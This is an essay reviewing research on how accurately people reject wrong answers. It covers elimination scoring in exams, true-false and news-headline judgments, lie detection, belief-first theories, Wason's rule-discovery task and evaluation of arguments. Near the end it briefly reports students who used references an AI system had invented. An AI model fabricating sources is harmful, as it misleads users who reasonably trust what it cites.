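In Newton and colleagues' main experiment, 64 science degree students answered 40 five-option questions, picking the right option on half of them and crossing out wrong options on the other half. On average, 64.6% of participants picked the right option, and 70% earned some credit when crossing out. Participants who crossed out the right option lost four points, which cancelled any points they gained from crossing out wrong ones, so only those who kept the right option earned credit. Participants therefore crossed out the right option at most 30% of the time, whereas they picked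 a wrong one 35.4% of the time.

Anyone who keeps two options is more likely to have the right one among them than someone who keeps only one, so this result doesn't by itself show that elimination is more reliable. It is fairer to compare individual rejections. Someone who picks one of five options implicitly rejects the other four, and a wrong pick means that one of those rejections is mistaken. By this count, about 91% of the pickers' implied rejections were correct. If the eliminators crossed out the right option on 30% of questions, 92.5% of their rejections were correct assuming they crossed out four options per question, or 90% assuming three. Crossing out options at random would have been correct 80% of the time.

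The Leuven results allow a similar estimate for real exams, assuming that marks were out of 20, as is usual in Belgium. At the first sitting of the 40-question Paediatrics exam, students who eliminated options scored an average of 14.98, equivalent to about 30 full marks out of 40. On average, they crossed out all but one option on 33.7 questions, kept several options on 5.7 and left the rest blank. The gap between 33.7 and 30 means that roughly four of their definite answers must have been wrong.

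| Paediatrics exam | Eliminators who crossed out the right option | Pickers who chose a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| First sitting | 8–19% of questions | about 15% of questions |
| Second sitting | 11–22% of questions | about 22% of questions |

The ranges are wide because the averages don't reveal how often students who hesitated had kept the right option. The low figures assume that they always had, and the high figures that they never had. The year group that eliminated in Paediatrics also had better grades overall, which favours elimination in this comparison. (The same calculation would be unsafe for Gynaecology, because two of the tables that Vanderoost and colleagues published disagree about which group earned which marks.)

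At the first sitting, between 95 and 98% of the rejections made by students who crossed out options were correct. This rate is less impressive than it sounds, because students who picked a single answer implicitly rejected the other options, and 96% of those rejections were correct.

On more than 80% of the Paediatrics questions, the students who answered by elimination crossed out every option but one, which is the same judgment as picking that option. They rejected options without also accepting one only when they stopped early, and the averages leave the accuracy of those answers uncertain.

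Many of the correct rejections were probably easy, too. Vanderoost and colleagues cite research finding that multiple-choice questions seldom contain more than two wrong options that students find tempting. If hardly anyone believes that insulin comes from the bowel, crossing out that option adds a correct rejection but takes little knowledge. Students and teachers at Leuven also objected that a future doctor could earn partial marks while failing to rule out a dangerously wrong option.

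*The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items* (Bechger, Maris and colleagues, 2003) describes a common statistical model in which a student first eliminates the options they recognise as wrong and then guesses among the rest. The model assumes that students never eliminate the right answer, so it can't be used to estimate how often misinformed students do.

Blumenfeld and Newman used a more promising design in *The Use of Multiple Regression In Evaluating Alternative Methods*, a paper they presented in 1973. They asked students in a course on educational testing to mark both the most likely and the least likely option for each question, so each student had to accept one option and reject another. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the combined score predicted how well students did on a project, but they also checked whether marking both options affected performance. Students got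 about 18 of 25 questions right whether or not they had to name the least likely option, so ruling out the worst option evidently did not help them find the best one.

Data of this kind could test for a special skill at rejecting. Under the model in which right options are more plausible on average but plausibility varies equally among right and wrong options, a student who picks 18 of 25 correctly should mark the right option as least likely less than once per test. If students made this mistake noticeably more often, they would be worse at rejecting than their picks imply, presumably because of misinformation. If they almost never made it, even on questions where all the wrong options were tempting, that would be evidence of a real advantage at rejecting. Bond and colleagues' paired answer sheets contain similar information, since each student both picked and eliminated options on every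 question, but the comparison they report is between marks.

### The effort of eliminating

Elimination also takes more mental effort than picking. Newton and colleagues asked participants to rate the mental effort of each format on a nine-point scale. Picking averaged 4.80 and eliminating 7.34, and 83% of participants found picking easier. Part of the difference came from the penalty, which applied only to elimination. When 50 new participants took the test without the penalty, the averages were 5.14 and 6.68, so the gap shrank from about 2.5 points to 1.5.

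The remaining gap doesn't show that rejecting an option is harder than accepting one. A participant who knows the answer makes one mark when picking and four when eliminating, and one who doesn't know it has to decide about each option separately. The ratings cover the whole task, so a single rejection could well take less effort than a single pick. Unfamiliarity probably contributed to the dislike of elimination too, but it can't explain all of it, because among 90 Swansea students who had already taken elimination exams, 53% preferred picking and 32% preferred eliminating.

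The Leuven students were more favourable to elimination. They reported less stress with it than with picking (3.10 against 3.63 on a five-point scale) and a slight overall preference for it that was not statistically significant. Only about a quarter of them answered the questionnaire. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that wrong picks lose marks at Leuven but not in Newton and colleagues' experiments. Students would rather guess and move on unless there is a penalty for guessing wrong, in which case they welcome a way to avoid it.

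Even so, the Leuven students strongly agreed that elimination took them longer. They spent some of the extra time filling in a circle for every option on the answer sheet, even when they already knew the answer.

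## Are people better at spotting false statements than at recognising true ones?

A student can reject a multiple-choice option because another looks better, but a single statement has no alternatives to compare it with. If half of the statements are false, a blind guesser is equally likely to be right by answering "true" or "false". Large amounts of data show that people judge true statements more accurately than false ones in true-false exams and when listening for lies, but do slightly better on false ones in many experiments with news headlines.

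None of these differences can show a special skill at accepting or rejecting. If a judge accepts a share *H* of the true statements and *F* of the false ones, the catch rate minus *H* equals 1 − (*H* + *F*). When half of the statements are false, *H* + *F* is twice the share of all statements that the judge accepts. The judge therefore does better on false statements than on true ones if they answer "false" more often than "true", and vice versa. Someone who calls every statement false, for example, has a perfect catch rate. To explain the differences, we need to know why people say "false" more readily in some settings than in others.

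### True-false exams

Rush, Rankin and White (2016), in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, analysed a year of exams for veterinary students at Kansas State University, including 236 true-false questions. Students averaged 95.2% correct when the statement was true and 92.3% when it was false. The true statements also separated strong students from weak ones less well. The top 27% of students by exam results beat the bottom 27% by an average of 6.8 percentage points on true statements and 10.8 points on false ones.

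Both differences make sense if students tend to answer "true" when unsure. Wright and Grosse (1985), in *Validity and Reliability of True-False Tests*, model examinees as either knowing an answer or guessing. Suppose that the veterinary students knew a share *s* of the answers and guessed "true" on a share *g* of the rest. They would then be right on

*s* + (1 − *s*)*g* of the true statements, and

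*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *g*) of the false ones.

The two add up to 1 + *s*. With 95.2% and 92.3%, *s* comes to 0.875 and *g* to about 0.62.

A student who doesn't know the answer but guesses "true" gets the mark whenever the statement is true, so false statements reveal ignorance better. If strong and weak students are equally likely to guess "true" when they don't know, with probability *g*, the gap between them on false statements should be *g*/(1 − *g*) times the gap on true ones. The gaps were 10.8 points on false statements and 6.8 on true ones, which gives a *g* of 0.61. This estimate could have differed from the first, so their agreement is decent evidence that both patterns came from students' tendency to guess "true" rather than from a special difficulty in recognising falsehoods.

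Still, the true and false questions concerned different facts, and the true ones may have been easier. James and Storm (2025), in *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, ruled this out by giving some students a true version of a statement and others a false version. For example, the true version of one statement had Joan of Arc taking a vow of chastity, and the false version had her taking a vow of silence. The 128 students were right on 76% of true statements and 56% of false ones. They answered half of the questions before reading the relevant text and half after, and the gap was much larger before reading, when they had to guess more.

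The lean towards answering "true" can distort marks badly. Suppose two students don't know the answers to the same 20 true-or-false questions, and 15 of the statements are false. If one always guesses "true" and the other always guesses "false", the first gets 5 marks and the second gets 15. Wright and Grosse found that an uneven answer key can shift scores by as much as a standard deviation. According to Rush and colleagues, test writers are advised to include more false statements than true ones. This penalises the habit of guessing "true" but doesn't remove it.

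Judging statements one at a time also looks much harder than choosing among them. Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025), in *Supporting comprehension*, describe an experiment in which Couch and colleagues gave students sets of four statements. When students had to choose one statement from the set, 67% of their answers were correct. When they had to mark each statement true or false, they got all four right only 36% of the time. One level of skill roughly predicts both results, so the gap doesn't show that students who chose correctly were unable to reject the other three statements. Someone who picks correctly from four options 67% of the time has a d' (a measure of skill at telling true statements from false ones) of about 1.4. With the same skill and no bias towards answering "true" or "false", that person would mark about 76% of single statements correctly, and would get all four in a set right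 about 33% of the time if the errors were independent.

### News headlines

The largest body of evidence for better rejection comes from research on misinformation. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. After all ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, true news averaged 0.60, which is 0.40 below the ideal rating of 1, and false news averaged 0.36, which is 0.36 above the ideal rating of 0. In standardised units, people were better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true by 0.32, much smaller than the difference of 1.12 between their ratings of true and false news.

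Pfänder and Altay aptly call this a skepticism bias. By the same arithmetic as before, it means only that the average of all ratings was slightly below the middle of the scale. The size of the bias also depended on the number of response options, which should not happen if it reflects a skill at spotting falsehoods. It was about 0.5 in studies with four-point scales, 0.2 with yes-or-no questions and close to zero with seven-point scales.

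Pfänder and Altay compared yes-or-no answers with graded ratings and concluded that the bias comes partly from wrong classifications and partly from degrees of confidence. Some false headlines may contain a fault that justifies a very low rating, while few true headlines give readers grounds for a very high one. That would be a real asymmetry, but the average ratings would be the same if readers were just reluctant to use the top of the scale.

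In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) analysed 256,337 individual judgments from 31 American experiments, instead of averages. Participants correctly judged 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones. They showed no overall tendency to favour "true" or "false", although individual experiments showed strong tendencies one way or the other. People's suspicion of news therefore does not seem stable enough for researchers to measure once and rely on afterwards.

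The choice of false headlines probably explains part of the variation. Most experimenters take them from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which have little reason to cover minor errors in dull reports, such as a wrong date. Three papers in Pfänder and Altay's collection instead drew headlines automatically from news outlets soon after publication. Their 10,170 American participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and leaned towards believing them.

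This reversal can occur without the participants being more trusting people. For example, a reader with a fixed cut-off for plausibility might accept 60% of true headlines. If the false headlines are subtle, the reader might accept 45% of them, and so be right about 55%. If they are blatant, the same reader might accept only 20%, and be right about 80%, while accuracy on true headlines stays at 60%. Response bias, c, moves from −0.06 to +0.29 even though the reader's cut-off is the same, because researchers measure c from the midpoint between true and false items, and the blatant items shift that midpoint. Measured bias and catch rates therefore both depend partly on the material.

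Results for single items show most clearly how much the material matters. Novak-Geiger (2023), in *Prevalence of neuromyths among psychology students*, tested 116 Austrian students on common beliefs about the brain. Of these students, 97% correctly rejected "The brain is not active when we sleep", but 91% accepted the false claim that students learn better when teaching matches their learning type. The average rate at which people reject false statements about the brain therefore depends heavily on how many easy and how many hard ones the questionnaire contains.

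Experimental settings can also encourage doubt. Participants know they are supposed to assess accuracy, and they often see headlines in the style of a Facebook post. The skepticism bias was 0.23 for plain headlines and 0.56 for headlines with a picture and an introductory sentence, but these were mostly different studies, so something other than the format may be responsible. Politics had a larger effect, and the comparison is better because the same participants rated headlines favoring each side. They showed no clear bias on news that suited their own side and a bias of 0.58 on news that suited the other, yet they could tell true from false about equally well in both cases. Partisans therefore reject the other side's false stories mostly because they are more skeptical of that side's news in general.

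Training can also make people seem more skilled than they are. Sultan and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham of interventions meant to help people spot misinformation. Participants caught more false news after the interventions, but only because they had become more likely to call any news false.

Outside the laboratory, that readiness leads people to reject many true stories, because false ones make up a small part of what most people read. If 5% of headlines were false and readers judged them as accurately as in Sultan and colleagues' data, only about one rejection in ten would be correct.

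### Truths and lies

People judging whether a speaker is lying are usually better at recognising true statements than at spotting false ones. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. The judges correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, or 54% overall. Taken at face value, these results mean that people recognise truths somewhat better than chance but detect lies worse than chance.

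Signal detection theory gives a less dramatic reading. The judges accepted 61% of truths and, since they caught 47% of lies, 53% of lies. With the formulas for sensitivity and response bias,

d' = z(0.61) − z(0.53) = 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20

c = −½ (0.28 + 0.08) = −0.18

The skill is very small and the lean is towards believing. A judge with the same d' and no lean would put the cut-off halfway between the two averages, at a distance of 0.10 from each, and would classify 54% of truths and 54% of lies correctly. The whole difference between 61% and 47% can therefore be response bias. (Bond and DePaulo also report a standardised accuracy of about 0.40, but that figure compares average accuracy with the differences between judges and is not a d'.)

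These judges' lean toward believing statements barely affects their overall accuracy, which is 54% with or without it. Their accusations are also at least as trustworthy as their acceptances, even though they catch a low share of lies. With equal numbers of truths and lies, 55% of their accusations and 54% of their acceptances would be correct.

The same calculation for the exams and for the pooled news verdicts gives the following:

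| Judgments | Correct on true | Correct on false | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinary exams (Rush and colleagues) | 95.2% | 92.3% | 3.1 | −0.12 |
| Quizzes on two texts (James and Storm) | 76% | 56% | 0.9 | −0.28 |
| News headlines (Sultan and colleagues) | 68.5% | 67.2% | 0.9 | −0.02 |
| Truths and lies (Bond and DePaulo) | 61% | 47% | 0.2 | −0.18 |

These values are rough, because averaging over people and items before applying the formulas blurs differences between them. Even so, the lean has little to do with skill. The veterinary students knew most of the answers and the lie judges could barely tell lies from truths, but their leans were similar. The quizzes and the headlines were about equally hard, but only the quizzes produced a marked lean.

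The communication researcher Levine explains why people believe lies with his truth-default theory. People are usually honest, so listeners presume honesty unless something gives them a reason not to. Levine measures this truth bias as the share of messages that people judge honest, whether or not they are. In Bond and DePaulo's data it is 57%. The bias automatically makes people more accurate on truths than on lies, which Levine calls the veracity effect.

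*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data from this perspective and notes that nearly all researchers use an even split of truths and lies. The split greatly affects what counts as good judgment. If only 10% of statements were lies, judges with these rates would be right about 60% of the time, and someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. The typical experiment shows people far more lies than they are used to, and then scores their trust as an error.

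### Does believing come first?

Levine's default concerns what people presume about each other. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues proposed a more radical idea, traced back to Spinoza, that nobody can understand a statement without at first believing it. On their account, accepting a statement is automatic, and rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. The rival view, named after Descartes, is that people can consider a statement before deciding whether to believe it.

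*On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief* (Peters, 2017) describes the two main experiments. In the first, from 1990, participants learned the meanings of invented words from statements such as "A monisha is a star". Each statement was followed by the word "true" or "false", and participants sometimes had to identify a tone while taking this in. Those who were interrupted later tended to remember false statements as true. In the second, from 1993, participants read crime reports in which false details appeared in red, and some had to search for digits at the same time. According to *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, these distracted readers recommended sentences nearly twice as long when the false details made the crime look worse as when they excused the criminal, whereas undistracted readers recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years respectively.

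If Gilbert were right, tired or hurried judges would reject fewer answers, both right and wrong, so their catch rate would fall. The rejections they still made could well be more trustworthy than usual, because they would reject an answer only when it seemed worth the effort.

Peters objects that the experiments only show what people do under distraction. Before that, a reader may suspend judgement about a statement, and accept it by default only when the distraction becomes too great. He also cites two sets of experiments as evidence against automatic belief. Richter and colleagues (2009) used statements about which people already had firm views, such as "Soft soap is edible", and distraction did not lead participants to accept the false ones. Hasson and colleagues (2005) showed a face with a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", and then asked whether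 a string of letters was an English word. Participants recognised "optimist" faster if the experimenters had marked the statement as true than if they had left its truth open. If everyone had automatically believed the unmarked statements, participants should have recognised the word equally fast in both cases.

Participants also had little reason to remember what an invented word did not mean. Learning that a monisha is a star tells you what the word means, but learning that it is not a star leaves almost every other meaning open.

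Later researchers also noticed that Gilbert's memory results mix what people remember with what they guess. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate the two. Their 208 participants read claims about made-up products, most with a badge that marked the claim as true or false. For one group 36 badges read "true" and 12 read "false", and for the other the numbers were reversed. When participants had forgotten which of the two badges a claim carried, the first group guessed "true" around 70% of the time and the second around 27%. Gilbert's account holds that the mind marks only falsehoods, so it predicts worse memory for "true" than for "false", but both groups remembered the two kinds of badge about equally well.

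Plausibility has a similar effect. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the 1990 experiment with claims about the real world. Participants mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, as Gilbert would expect, but more often mistook true statements for false ones when they were implausible. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, tested 328 people with statements such as "In France, you can marry a dead person", which is true. The reversal was weaker, and it was not significant on the measure they had chosen in advance. Plausibility clearly affected guessing in their model, though. People who had forgotten the verdict guessed "true" for 54 to 65% of plausible statements and only 29 to 36% of implausible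 ones.

Hurrying people is a more direct test of the claim about effort. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that participants became worse at telling true headlines from false ones when they had to judge quickly. They already leaned towards answering "false", and time pressure did not shift this leaning towards "true".

Some evidence still favours Gilbert. In *Processing of veracity cues*, participants read connected accounts of events and again misremembered false details as true more often than true details as false. That may be because details that fit into a coherent story are plausible, or because readers accept what they read before evaluating it. The strong claim that people believe everything they understand looks hard to defend. It seems much safer to say that distracted people with no relevant knowledge fall back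 on what they expect, which in ordinary life is mostly the truth.

### What tips people towards belief or doubt?

People's expectations about how often claims are false explain more of these results than any general trait of human judgment. Nadarevic and Bell reversed people's guesses by changing how many claims were false and telling them so. Exam candidates spend most of their time with textbooks, where nearly every sentence is true, while readers of online news have heard many warnings about false stories. Levine and the psychologist Chris Street disagree about the mechanism. Their *Lie–truth judgments* (2024) compares truth-default theory with Street's "adaptive lie detector" account, in which people use reliable clues if they have any and otherwise go by what usually happens in that kind of situation. Both theories allow for people to lean towards doubt when they have reason to expect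 lies.

People's tendency to answer "true" or "false" also depends on the statement and on who is judging it. In Sultan and colleagues' data, people were more inclined to call a headline true if it seemed familiar or suited their politics. Older participants and those who did better on tests of analytical thinking were more inclined to call headlines false, but they were also better at telling true from false, so skill partly explains why they caught more false headlines. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) found no evidence that a trusting personality affects judgments of truth.

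Following expectations is also sensible for judges with little skill. If 60% of statements are true, a judge with the d' of 0.20 found in lie detection would be right most often by accepting about 98% of the true statements and 97% of the false ones. The clues are so weak that they should hardly ever outweigh even a modest majority. An expert with a d' of 3 can judge each statement on its merits, and should set almost the same cut-off whether 40% or 60% of the statements are true.

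A judge outside their own field is closer to the first case, and whether their lean helps them depends on whether the expectation behind it still holds. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) begins with students who used references that an AI system had made up. Authors rarely invent references, so readers who accepted them without checking were nearly always right until the references came from an AI system.

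## Do people look for evidence against an answer, and does it help them?

A reader who looked up one of those invented references would have found nothing and could have rejected it at once. Most readers could have checked but saw no reason to. To reject a wrong answer, a judge has to recognise evidence against it, and often has to look for that evidence first. A judge who recognises such evidence but seldom looks for it will rarely reject an answer, will usually be right when they do, and will accept many wrong answers.

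### Three numbers and a hidden rule

The classic experiment on whether people look for refutations requires almost no subject knowledge. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each, and Wason said whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

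The rule was "any three numbers in ascending order", but most students thought of a narrower one. One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, got a "yes" each time, and announced that each number had to be two more than the last. Of the 29 students, six gave the right rule at their first announcement, 22 gave a wrong one, and one never announced a rule.

A "yes" to a set such as 5, 10, 15 refutes a student's guess that the rule is "going up by two". A "no" to 6, 4, 2 doesn't refute it, because the guess excludes that set too. The ratio of sets that conflicted with students' written ideas to sets that agreed with them was about 1.8 to 1 for the six successful students and about 1 to 4 for the 22 who went wrong. The successful students also tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, against 3.7 for the others, so patience may explain part of their success.

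Many students recovered quickly once Wason told them they were wrong. Of the thirteen who made only one wrong announcement, ten got the rule right at their next attempt. They could evidently use a refutation when someone gave them one. But in 16 of 31 cases, the first set a student wrote after a wrong announcement still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected. Some students also announced the same rule again in different words. One student, who gave up after 45 minutes, said that the middle number was the mean of the other two, heard that this was wrong, and later announced that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two.

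### Looking where the answer should hold

Later psychologists often described Wason's students as suffering from "confirmation bias". Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought that the students had used a sensible method on a task designed to make it fail. In this method, which they called the positive test strategy, people test a hypothesis by examining cases where they expect the answer to be "yes". Such a test can sometimes refute the hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the truth, which the person testing it doesn't know.

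Suppose a student believes the rule is "going up by two" and tries 1, 3, 5. If the real rule is "three even numbers", the reply is "no", and that one test disproves the student's idea. If the real rule is "ascending numbers", every set that goes up by two gets a "yes", so testing such sets can never show the student that the idea is wrong.

| Real rule | Testing sets that go up by two | Testing sets that do not |
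|---|---|---|
| Ascending numbers | Cannot refute, since all of them fit | Can refute: 5, 10, 15 fits |
| Three even numbers | Can refute: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | Can refute: 4, 6, 2 fits |
| Consecutive even numbers | Can refute: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | Cannot refute, since none of them fits |

Klayman and Ha then ask which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong hypothesis when the truth is unknown. In one example, 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's proposed risk profile also picks out 100 people, of whom 40 have it. The profile is wrong about the 60 healthy people who fit it and the 60 sick people who don't. If the doctor examines someone who fits the profile (a positive test), the chance of finding an error is 60%. If the doctor examines someone who doesn't (a negative test), the chance is 60 in 9,900, or about 0.6%. In general, when the hypothesis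 covers about as many cases as the thing it is meant to predict, and that thing has a frequency of *t*, a positive test is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as likely to refute the hypothesis as a negative one, or 99 times in this example. Most things that people try to explain or predict are fairly rare, so positive tests are usually more likely to refute a wrong hypothesis.

Wason's task does not fit the assumption about size. Three different numbers written in random order will ascend one time in six, but they will hardly ever go up by exactly two, so the students' hypothesis was far too narrow. Four sets written at random would have refuted it about half the time, which is more often than the students did with roughly as many carefully chosen sets.

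An answer that is too narrow causes the same problem outside the laboratory. A reader who checks a list of a drug's side effects item by item will find false entries but not missing ones. To find the missing ones, the reader has to start with the side effects patients have or with another list.

Some questions are useless as tests because no answer would count against the hypothesis. Klayman and Ha describe experiments by Mark Snyder and William Swann in which people who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" An introvert can answer that as easily as an extrovert can. "Do you like parties?" is also a positive test, but an introvert may well say no.

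A test can be worth running even if it doesn't refute the answer. Suppose a judge thinks an answer is 50% likely to be right, and knows a check that every right answer passes and 40% of wrong ones fail. The answer has a 20% chance of failing, which would lower the judge's confidence by 50 points to zero, and an 80% chance of passing, which would raise it by 12.5 points. Weighted by probability, each result contributes ten points of change. Klayman and Ha show that this balance holds generally. When a hypothesis is reasonably likely to be true, a refutation changes confidence a lot but is correspondingly rare.

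Their account also suggests why people might trust their rejections too much. A university admissions panel can see how the students it admitted did, but not how the students it rejected would have done, so it discovers its mistaken acceptances but hardly any of its mistaken rejections. People judging answers have the same problem if nobody rechecks the answers they rejected.

### Telling people to refute

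If people fail because they don't look for refutations, telling them to should help. The psychologist Fenna Poletiek tried this in 1996 with the 2-4-6 task, in an experiment described in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth* (Cowley and Byrne, 2005). Participants made their best guess at the rule, then chose sets to try and said which reply they expected. When told to test their guess, they chose sets that fitted it and expected a "yes" 86% of the time. When told to get their guess rejected, they did this 32% of the time. Another 54% of the time, they chose sets that didn't fit the guess and expected a "no", so they still expected the guess to survive.

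People told to refute their guess tried many more sets of numbers of the kind that could refute it. Poletiek concluded that people can't make sense of an instruction to falsify, because they naturally expect their best guess to pass whatever test they choose. That is a fair point about expectations, but it understates the instruction's effect. The reply to 5, 10, 15 is "yes" whatever the participant expected, and it refutes "going up by two". However, someone who expects a "no" may well choose 6, 4, 2, which gets one and leaves the guess untouched.

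Timing also seems to matter. Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney (1978) asked people to work out the laws governing particles in an artificial universe on a computer. According to Cowley and Byrne (2004), in *Chess Masters’ Hypothesis Testing*, those who succeeded tended to look for confirmation early on, and tried to refute a hypothesis only when it already had good support. Nearly every early idea about a hard problem is wrong somewhere, so refuting one is easy and gives little guidance about what to keep. But the people who succeeded may have been better at the task for other reasons.

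People also test more widely when they have plenty of tests available and nobody is pressing them for a quick answer, according to work by Michael and Margaret Gorman that Klayman and Ha cite. Tweney and colleagues (1980) improved performance by changing only the replies. Instead of answering "yes" or "no", they told participants whether each set was a "DAX" or a "MED". Ascending sets were DAX and all others were MED. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the problem much more often, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and looked for examples of both. Having a second hypothesis to support gave them the help that Poletiek's instruction to try to disprove the first one was meant to give.

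All of this assumes that the replies are correct. Suppose the experimenter gives the wrong reply one time in ten. A participant is 80% sure of a hypothesis and tries a set that fits it, knowing that if the hypothesis is wrong, the set has an even chance of breaking the real rule. A "no" should lower the participant's confidence only to 44%, because the reply may be false. If the participant tries the same set again and gets a second "no", confidence should fall to about 9% (assuming that the errors are independent). Repeating a test that went badly is therefore useful when feedback can be wrong, though it would add nothing if feedback were perfect. Klayman and Ha's general advice for fallible feedback is to choose the test whose chance of refuting the hypothesis exceeds the unavoidable error rate by the most.

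### Other people's mistakes

Scientists don't usually have to refute their own theories, because their rivals are willing to do it. Cowley and Byrne tested whether ordinary people are also more willing to look for evidence against someone else's hypothesis than against their own. They gave 32 members of the public the hypothesis "even numbers ascending in twos" for the 2-4-6 task. Half were told that the hypothesis was their own, and half that it belonged to someone called Peter. In 32% of their tests, people with Peter's hypothesis tried a set of numbers that did not fit it and expected a "yes". The figure was 7% for people who were told the hypothesis was their own, but this difference was not statistically reliable. After testing, ten of the 16 people with Peter's hypothesis abandoned it, compared with four of the 16 who thought of it as theirs.

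The second difference is more striking, but with groups this small, an exact test shows that chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction about 7% of the time. A bigger problem for assessing sound rejection is that the hypothesis was false for all 32 people, so everyone who abandoned it was correct. The same result would appear if people were quicker to drop Peter's ideas, good or bad. To distinguish skill from this tendency, the study would have needed to give some people a true hypothesis.

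In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) studied both right and wrong answers. They gave people five logic problems online and asked for an answer and a reason for each. They then showed each problem again, with the participant's earlier answer and someone else's answer and argument, and let participants change their minds. To keep the arguments the same, on one problem they secretly presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's own.

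Roughly half of the participants later said that they had noticed. The rest rejected their own arguments more often than not, and were more likely to reject the bad ones:

| | Own argument for a wrong answer | Own argument for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 42 of 64 rejected (66%) | 18 of 44 rejected (41%) |
| Second experiment | 34 of 49 rejected (69%) | 16 of 37 rejected (43%) |

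Across all the experiments, 69% of rejections were correct, compared with 56% of acceptances. But 58% of the arguments were for wrong answers. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same people would have been correct in about 62% of their rejections and 64% of their acceptances. Their d' was about 0.65, with a slight lean towards rejecting (c of 0.12), so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones but were not especially good at rejecting wrong ones.

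The study's design makes it hard to separate rejecting a wrong answer from confirming a right one. Whenever a participant's own answer was wrong, Trouche and colleagues replaced it with the right one. Someone who rejected the bad argument therefore kept the right answer, and may have done so because the right answer looked right.

The second experiment does give fairly good evidence that people judged their own arguments better when these were presented as someone else's than when they wrote them. Participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and had a chance to revise. At that stage, the people who later missed the swap changed 24% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones, so writing an argument did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A few minutes later, when the same argument was presented as someone else's, they could tell the difference.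 They also saw a rival answer at this later stage, which may have helped by itself, much as a second rule helped in the DAX and MED version of Wason's task. These results exclude the people who noticed the swap, who had more often solved the problem correctly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that some of those who remained were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

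Trouche and colleagues think people are critical of an argument because they disagree with its conclusion, not because of who wrote it. Participants who believed they had given a different answer had a reason to disagree. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment on trust that supports this view. It presented equally strong arguments as coming from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated them.

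People examine arguments more closely when they disagree with them, but they also reject some for reasons that have little to do with quality. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) set out to replicate a more recent finding that prior beliefs affect how good an everyday argument seems more than its actual quality does. Scrutiny is more likely to help with logic problems that have one provable answer, because anyone who thinks harder about them has a decent chance of reaching it.

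Raters who judge somebody else's answer are not defending their own work, which should help. But raters who could not have produced the answer often have no opinion for it to contradict, and it was this kind of contradiction that made Trouche and colleagues' participants look hard. When such raters do disagree with an answer, it may be because they have a mistaken belief about the subject.

### Knowing enough to refute

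Cowley and Byrne found their largest difference between groups in another experiment with Peter and his narrow hypothesis, when they told one group that the real rule was "any ascending numbers" and didn't tell the other. Of the number sets the informed group tried, 90% were deliberate and effective attempts to refute Peter, such as 15, 17, 19, compared with 22% in the uninformed group. This proves, as Cowley and Byrne say, that people can falsify consistently. It also shows that refuting a wrong answer is much easier for people who know the right one, because they know exactly where the two differ.

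People who don't know the whole truth can still look for evidence against a claim if they know what would violate it. In another of Wason's tasks, participants see four cards showing, say, E, K, 4 and 7, and have to decide which to turn over to test the claim that every card with a vowel on its front has an even number on its back. They need E and 7, since only a vowel with an odd number would refute the claim, but most choose E alone or E and 4. Klayman and Ha describe a version set in a bar, where the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. People check the beer drinkers and the under-19s far more reliably, because the logic is the same but they know what breaking a drinking law involves. The rule doesn't have to be a familiar social one. In *Set size, assertion form, thematic content and sampling in the selection task*, Nickerson, Butler and Barch (2017) found that participants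 did much better than usual with rules about letters and numbers or about taxicabs, and that performance depended on how many things the rule covered.

Cowley and Byrne's chess study compared players with more and less knowledge of the game. Five were masters, one of them a grandmaster, and five were "novices", who were in fact experienced players with much lower ratings. The players thought aloud for three minutes about each of three positions from real games, and said whether each line of play they had considered would turn out well, badly or neutrally for them. The researchers checked these verdicts with the chess program Fritz 8. On average, the masters correctly identified 3.2 lines as bad for themselves, and the novices 1.2. The novices thought that 2.6 bad lines were good, against 1.6 for the masters, though this second difference was not statistically reliable.

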